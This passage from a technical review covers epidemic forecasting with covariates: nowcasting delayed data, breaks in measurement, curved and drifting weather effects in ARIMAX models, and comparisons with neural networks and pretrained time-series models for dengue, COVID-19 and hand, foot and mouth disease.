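Wolffram and colleagues used three forecasting models: a seasonal count model with autoregressive terms, a method based on decision trees, and a neural network. Averaging the three gave the best overall WIS. Using the nowcasts gave better forecasts than using the incomplete figures or discarding the latest one, especially at short horizons. For the seasonal count model, however, discarding the latest figure worked slightly better three and four weeks ahead.

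Giving the models the final figures, which aren't available in time for real forecasts, instead of nowcasts improved the seasonal count model a little further but sometimes made the other two slightly worse. Wolffram and colleagues suggest that the nowcasts had made those two models' intervals wider and more realistic. For total hospitalizations, the 95% intervals mostly contained 90% to 95% of outcomes. For separate age groups, coverage fell to about 80% in some models, partly because the researchers had too few archived releases to estimate each group's reporting delays.

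The evidence comes from one season, with an unusual double peak that the models did not predict. Wolffram and colleagues also tested the number of doctor visits for acute respiratory infections as a covariate. These visits sometimes rose shortly before hospitalizations did, but adding them made almost no difference to the tree-based model and made the neural network clearly worse. Correcting the latest values of the disease series was more useful than adding this covariate.

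Even a perfect nowcast has a limited effect on forecasts. Osthus and colleagues added nowcasts based on Google searches to a US influenza model, to fill in the week that had no official figure yet. The model's skill, meaning the typical probability it gave to outcomes close to the true one, was 0.368 without a nowcast, 0.402 with one, and 0.442 with the true final figure. The nowcasts therefore achieved almost half of the possible gain, most of it in short-term forecasts. But they made those forecasts worse in December and early January, when influenza usually rises fastest.

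Covariates with slow revisions are harder to nowcast, because the analyst must wait for final values before training a model on them. Tang and colleagues predict final values for both counts and percentages, and wait no more than 60 days. A longer wait would give more accurate final values, but the training examples would be older and might no longer represent how reports arrive.

### When the measurement changes

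Archived vintages and nowcasts do not solve the fourth problem, a change in how an agency measures the covariate. The new figures may be complete and correct by the agency's new rules but no longer comparable with the earlier figures. Google's changes to its search data caused a similar problem.

Case reporting changed during the test period used by Reich and colleagues. Massachusetts stopped publishing new COVID-19 cases at weekends in July 2021, and California did the same in April 2022, so the daily data contained regular zeros followed by a large catch-up figure. Models that had performed well on earlier data became much less accurate. Reich and colleagues replaced each run of zeros and the next day's count with their average, so 0, 0 and 300 became 100, 100 and 100, and then selected the models again. They acknowledge that making this change after seeing the test results weakened the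 test, although a forecaster at the time would probably have noticed the zeros and done something similar.

A gradual change is harder to notice. As home tests spread in 2021 and 2022, many infections no longer appeared in official counts. If the share of infections recorded falls from half to a quarter, each recorded case represents twice as many infections, and the coefficient on recorded cases in a model of hospital admissions should double. A model trained on the earlier data would predict too few admissions.

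Mellor and colleagues recommend checking the relation separately in different periods, such as before and after a change in testing policy. Both the coefficient and the lag can change between periods. In Massachusetts, COVID-19 cases rose before hospital admissions in spring 2021 but after them in summer 2022, so no single lag would have suited both waves.

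## When is one fixed, linear effect too simple?

An ordinary ARIMAX model gives each covariate one slope, so a one-degree rise in temperature has the same effect in a cool week as in a hot one, and in 2016 as in 2023. This is too simple when the effect depends on the covariate's level or changes over time. An analyst can allow for both within an ARIMAX model, but only by estimating more parameters from the same few years of data. Neural networks and other flexible models can fit curves without the analyst specifying their shape, but there is little good evidence that weather data improves their forecasts more than it improves those of ARIMAX models.

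### Effects that bend

Warmth speeds up the development of the dengue virus in mosquitoes, but extreme heat kills the mosquitoes, so transmission rises with temperature and then falls. Suppose weekly cases peak at 29 °C and are lower by 2(x − 29)² at any other temperature x. At 25 °C or 33 °C, there are 32 fewer cases than at the peak. If temperatures in the training data are spread evenly from 25 to 33 °C, the best straight line is flat and the correlation is zero, so screening by cross-correlation would discard temperature despite its strong effect.

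If the training temperatures range from 21 to 29 °C instead, the best-fitting line rises by 16 cases per degree. In a week at 33 °C, it would predict 117 more cases than the true curve does.

A curved relationship can also produce opposite slopes in different places. Rahman and Chowdhury (2022), in *A data-driven eXtreme gradient boosting machine learning model to predict COVID-19 transmission*, fitted ARIMAX models to daily cases in eight South Asian countries. Higher air pressure went with more cases in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but fewer in India. However, they searched six weather variables at 31 lags in each country, and the lags chosen for pressure were 28, 13 and 9 days, so chance is at least as likely an explanation as a curve.

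### Fitting a curve

An ARIMAX model has to be linear only in its coefficients, so the analyst can transform a covariate and supply the result as a new covariate.

| Shape of the effect | Terms in the model | Coefficients | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | x and x² | 2 | Many weeks on both sides of the peak |
| Starts above a threshold c | The excess of x over c, or zero | 1, plus the choice of c | Weeks well above c in several years |
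| Levels off | log(1 + x) | 1 | Both low and high values |
| Unknown smooth curve | Spline terms | Usually 3–5 | Weeks across the whole range |
| Depends on a second covariate z | x, z and x × z | 3 | All combinations of high and low x and z |

With a squared term, the effect of a covariate x peaks at −β₁/(2β₂), where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients of x and x². In the Rio de Janeiro data that Chen and Moraga used, weekly temperatures ranged from 15.6 to 30.6 °C. If dengue peaked at 29 °C there, the data would include few weeks for estimating the decline above that temperature.

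Rainfall often needs a transformation because a few days bring most of the rain. *Comparison of ARIMA and LSTM in Forecasting the Incidence of HFMD* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports daily rainfall in Ningbo, China, from 2014 to 2017. At least half the days were dry, three-quarters had no more than 3.3 mm, and the wettest had 276 mm. A linear rainfall term gives the wettest day 84 times the effect of a day with 3.3 mm. Using log(1 + x), where x is rainfall in millimetres, reduces this to about four times.

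A spline joins several short curves smoothly, and each added lag needs its own set of coefficients. Four coefficients at each of four lags make 16 to estimate. If the covariate had no effect, estimating them from five years of weekly data would raise the mean squared error by about 7%, enough to cancel a typical gain from weather. Smooth curves had more success in *Dengue forecasting in São Paulo city with generalized additive models* (Baquero, Santana and Chiaravalloti-Neto, 2018), where the best model added up curves for past cases and weather and outperformed seasonal ARIMA models and neural networks. The models differed in other ways too, so the curves may not explain the whole advantage.

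Adding the product of rain and temperature, x × z, lets the effect of rain depend on temperature. Jafari describes a mosquito experiment with this kind of interaction, in which the watering schedule mattered only in warm cages. An interaction between temperature and humidity would be hard to estimate from Rio's data, because hot weeks there tended to have low humidity and few weeks were both hot and humid.

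The analyst should square the temperature before differencing it, because squaring the change gives the same value for a warming and a cooling of equal size. Curves also complicate forecasts that rely on predicted weather. If the predicted temperature is 29 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the curve above gives no loss of cases at 29 °C, but the average loss over the possible temperatures is 2 × 2² = 8 cases. Simulating many temperature paths accounts for this uncertainty.

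### Yinchuan in 2020

*The indirect impacts of nonpharmacological COVID-19 control measures on other infectious diseases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses ARIMAX models to estimate how much COVID-19 restrictions affected many other infections in Yinchuan, a city in northwestern China. It fits transfer function models to monthly data from 2013 to 2019, with four weather variables, six air pollutants and the number of health workers as candidate covariates, then compares the predicted cases for 2020 with those reported.

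This use of ARIMAX is counterfactual. The model estimates in retrospect what would have happened without the restrictions, so it can use the covariate values observed in 2020.

| Disease group | Yearly average, 2013–2019 | Expected, 2020 | Reported, 2020 | Difference from expected, whole year | Difference from expected, before the emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 2,568 | 4,307 | 1,496 | −65% | −39% |
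| Intestinal | 9,634 | 11,449 | 4,757 | −58% | +99% |
| Sexually transmitted or bloodborne | 3,100 | 3,256 | 2,116 | −35% | −5% |
| Animal- or vector-borne | 409 | 443 | 650 | +47% | +7% |

The estimate assumes the model would have predicted 2020 correctly without the restrictions, but the last column casts doubt on this. In the first weeks of January, before the emergency response, respiratory cases were already 39% below the expected number, although they were 13% above the average for those weeks in earlier years. Intestinal cases were twice the expected number. If the model overestimated respiratory cases by the same proportion all year, the restrictions reduced them by about 43%, not 65%. Some people may have become cautious before the official response, but that would not explain the excess of intestinal cases.

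The restrictions must also not affect the covariates. Weather meets this condition, but air pollution probably doesn't, because restrictions reduce traffic. If the model links lower pollution to fewer respiratory infections, its "expected" count already includes part of the restrictions' effect, which it is meant to help measure. Finally, reporting must not have changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strained medical services and strict controls may have left some cases unreported.

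Across all diseases, cases were 50% below the expected number, but the 95% interval is wide, from 8% to 66%. Liu and colleagues report that the reduction shrank from 66% under the strictest emergency level to 53% under the loosest. However, the interval for the strictest level runs from a 66% increase to an 81% reduction, so it is uncertain whether the reduction shrank.

The disruption still affects forecasts after the restrictions end. Yinchuan had 258 cases of hand, foot and mouth disease in 2020, compared with an average of 3,801. A model with a seasonal difference would start its 2021 forecast from those 258 cases. Pulse dummies for the disrupted months would prevent this.

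The effect of weather can appear to change only because the number of cases has changed. If restrictions halve all transmission, an effect of 10 cases per degree becomes 5. In a model of logged cases, the slope stays the same and only the level falls, so taking logs may remove the apparent change in the coefficient.

### Recent data or enough data

When a coefficient does change, the length of the training window matters. With a rolling window of W weeks and a coefficient that drifts at random, the squared error of the estimate is roughly

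σ²/(Wv) + qW/3

where q is the variance of the coefficient's weekly change and, as before, σ² is the noise variance and v the covariate's unexplained variance. The first term falls as the window grows, and the second rises. The best window is √(3σ²/(qv)).

Suppose that in the same invented town, where σ is 20 cases and v is 9, the effect of 1.5 cases per degree typically drifts by 0.5 in a year.

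| Treatment of temperature | Added to the mean squared forecast error |
|---|---|
| Included, 1-year window | 8.4 |
| Included, 3.2-year window | 4.8 |
| Included, 10-year window | 8.3 |
| Left out | 20.3 |

The best window is a little over three years, and one year is about as bad as ten. This calculation covers only the temperature coefficient, and the model's seasonal terms may need a longer window. Chen and Moraga, who used six years in Rio, say users should tune the window length.

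A time-varying coefficient avoids a sharp cutoff. The coefficient follows a random walk, βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, where ηₜ has variance q. After each forecast error, the Kalman filter updates the estimate of the coefficient. In the invented town, if a week is 3 degrees warmer than expected and has 20 more cases than forecast, the filter raises the coefficient only from 1.5 to about 1.57, because most of a weekly error is noise. After a sudden change in the true coefficient, the estimate would take more than a year to move halfway to the new value. The analyst must also estimate q, which is difficult with a short series.

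### Checking for a break

If the date of a possible change is known, such as the start of a lockdown, the analyst can fit the model separately before and after it. The Chow test compares the sums of squared errors:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum for one model over the whole period, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two parts, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of weeks. With S = 40,000, S₁ + S₂ = 36,000, k = 3 and n = 104, F is 3.6. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 2.7, so the coefficients appear to have changed. If the analyst tries every possible date and keeps the largest F, the threshold rises to about 4.7, and an F of 3.6 is no longer significant. The test assumes independent errors of constant variance, so the model needs adequate autoregressive terms.

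To test whether one covariate's slope changed, the analyst can add the product of that covariate and a step dummy. The product's coefficient is the change in slope. Even if the break is significant, dropping the old data may not improve forecasts, since the new period may be too short to estimate the new slope. The slope may also change repeatedly, as it did for wastewater and hospital admissions in Virginia.

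### Hand, foot and mouth disease in Ningbo

Neural networks can learn curved effects and interactions from data. In Ningbo, Zhang and colleagues compared ARIMA with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from one day to the next. They trained both on daily cases from January 2014 to November 2017 and forecast December 2017 one day at a time.

| Model | RMSE without weather | RMSE with weather | Change |
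|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(5,1,4) | 12.43 | 14.73 | +19% |
| LSTM | 11.20 | 10.78 | −4% |

Adding weather to the ARIMA model lowered its AIC by 17 points but made its forecasts worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weather has a nonlinear effect on the disease, which the LSTM can represent but an ordinary ARIMAX cannot.

The evidence is too weak to support this explanation. The test covered one 31-day winter month, and the researchers chose the LSTM settings that gave the lowest error in that same month. Across the ten settings they list for each version, the median error was 12.5 without weather data and 13.3 with it. Adding weather data therefore helped the best setting but not the typical one, and a typical LSTM without weather data was no better than ARIMA.

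The best LSTM also used the previous 60 days of weather, while the ARIMAX model used same-day weather. The LSTM's small gain could therefore come from lagged effects instead of nonlinear ones. Adding lagged and squared temperatures to the ARIMAX model would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Machine learning and dengue in Rio

Chen and Moraga (medRxiv 2024; journal version 2025) tested dengue forecasts over a longer period of two years. They compared ARIMAX models with an LSTM, a support vector machine (which fits a smooth nonlinear function), two methods based on decision trees, and Prophet. The table gives the RMSE with and without same-week temperature and humidity.

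| Model | 1 week, no weather | 1 week, weather | 4 weeks, no weather | 4 weeks, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA or ARIMAX | 124 | 128 | 277 | 279 |
| LSTM | 119 | 102 | 237 | 223 |
| Support vector machine | 131 | 176 | 243 | 281 |
| Random forest | 135 | 621 | 295 | 635 |
| XGBoost | 156 | 645 | 314 | 654 |
| Prophet | 310 | 294 | 382 | 373 |

Adding weather data reduced the LSTM's error by 15% one week ahead and 6% four weeks ahead. It made three of the other four machine-learning methods worse, so flexibility alone was not enough. The results for random forest and XGBoost look like a fault in the setup. Their errors with weather are almost the same at one week as at four, as one would expect if the models had lost access to recent case counts.

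Adding lagged weather data improved the ARIMAX forecasts four weeks ahead but raised the LSTM's error at that horizon to 251. The LSTM without weather data was more accurate than either model with lagged weather.

In the preprint, Chen and Moraga also improved accuracy by averaging the forecasts of ARIMA and LSTM models that did not use weather data. The averaged forecast had an RMSE of 108 one week ahead, lower than either model alone. The LSTM's 95% intervals were less reliable than ARIMA's, containing 81% of outcomes one week ahead, compared with 87%, when neither model used weather data.

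Comparisons with XGBoost also conflict. Rahman and Chowdhury found that XGBoost predicted COVID-19 cases better than ARIMAX in most of the eight South Asian countries they studied, but ARIMAX was more accurate in a study of Cyprus. Both South Asian models used weather data, so that study doesn't show which model gained more from it.

### Pretrained models

Recent work uses pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models. These large neural networks are trained on many series from different fields and can forecast a new series from its history without being fitted to it.

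Not all time-series foundation models accept covariates, and some treat them much as ARIMAX does. *Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026), a study of solar power, describes how five models handle them. TiRex and Moirai 2.0 do not use covariates. Google's TimesFM 2.5 adds a separate linear regression on them, so each covariate still has a single linear effect. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS process the covariates and the main series together, so they can represent nonlinear effects and interactions. *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models*, a study of emergency departments, notes that the regression added to TimesFM needs the covariates' future values, a difficulty it shares with ARIMAX.

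These models already do well on disease data without covariates. *A comparative study of time series foundation models* tested TimesFM and Moirai on weekly hand, foot and mouth disease data from Korea, Singapore and Chongqing. ARIMA and Moirai did about equally well one week ahead, but TimesFM was best in all three places five weeks ahead when it had 100 weeks of history.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) forecast respiratory illness in 31 European countries from October 2024 to January 2026, using only past incidence. It was competitive with the combined forecast of Europe's RespiCast hub one week ahead and better at longer horizons. Forecasting all the countries together improved the results further, so case counts from other countries helped too. However, the hub's teams worked in real time, so the comparison is fair only if Chronos-2 also used unrevised data.

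Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing covariates in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*. They forecast monthly dengue in about 2,450 Mexican municipalities with TimesFM, then adjusted the forecasts using a numerical profile of each place, which Google had derived from searches, movement, weather and other data. The adjustment significantly lowered the WIS one month ahead but not three or six months ahead. Even at one month, it helped in only 48% of municipalities, mostly where dengue was spreading.

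The profiles came from October 2023 alone and stayed fixed for forecasts from 2020 to 2025. They can therefore show which places are prone to dengue, but not which months are unusually wet.

None of these disease studies reports results for the same pretrained model with and without time-varying weather data. Ansari and colleagues made this comparison for river flow in 1,582 German catchments. Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.15 without weather data and 0.68 with it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Such a model can therefore use weather data when weather drives the outcome and its values are known. Models differ in this ability. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026) found that TabPFN-TS used covariates better than Chronos-2 in simple simulations, especially at short horizons, although Chronos-2 is stronger on large benchmarks.
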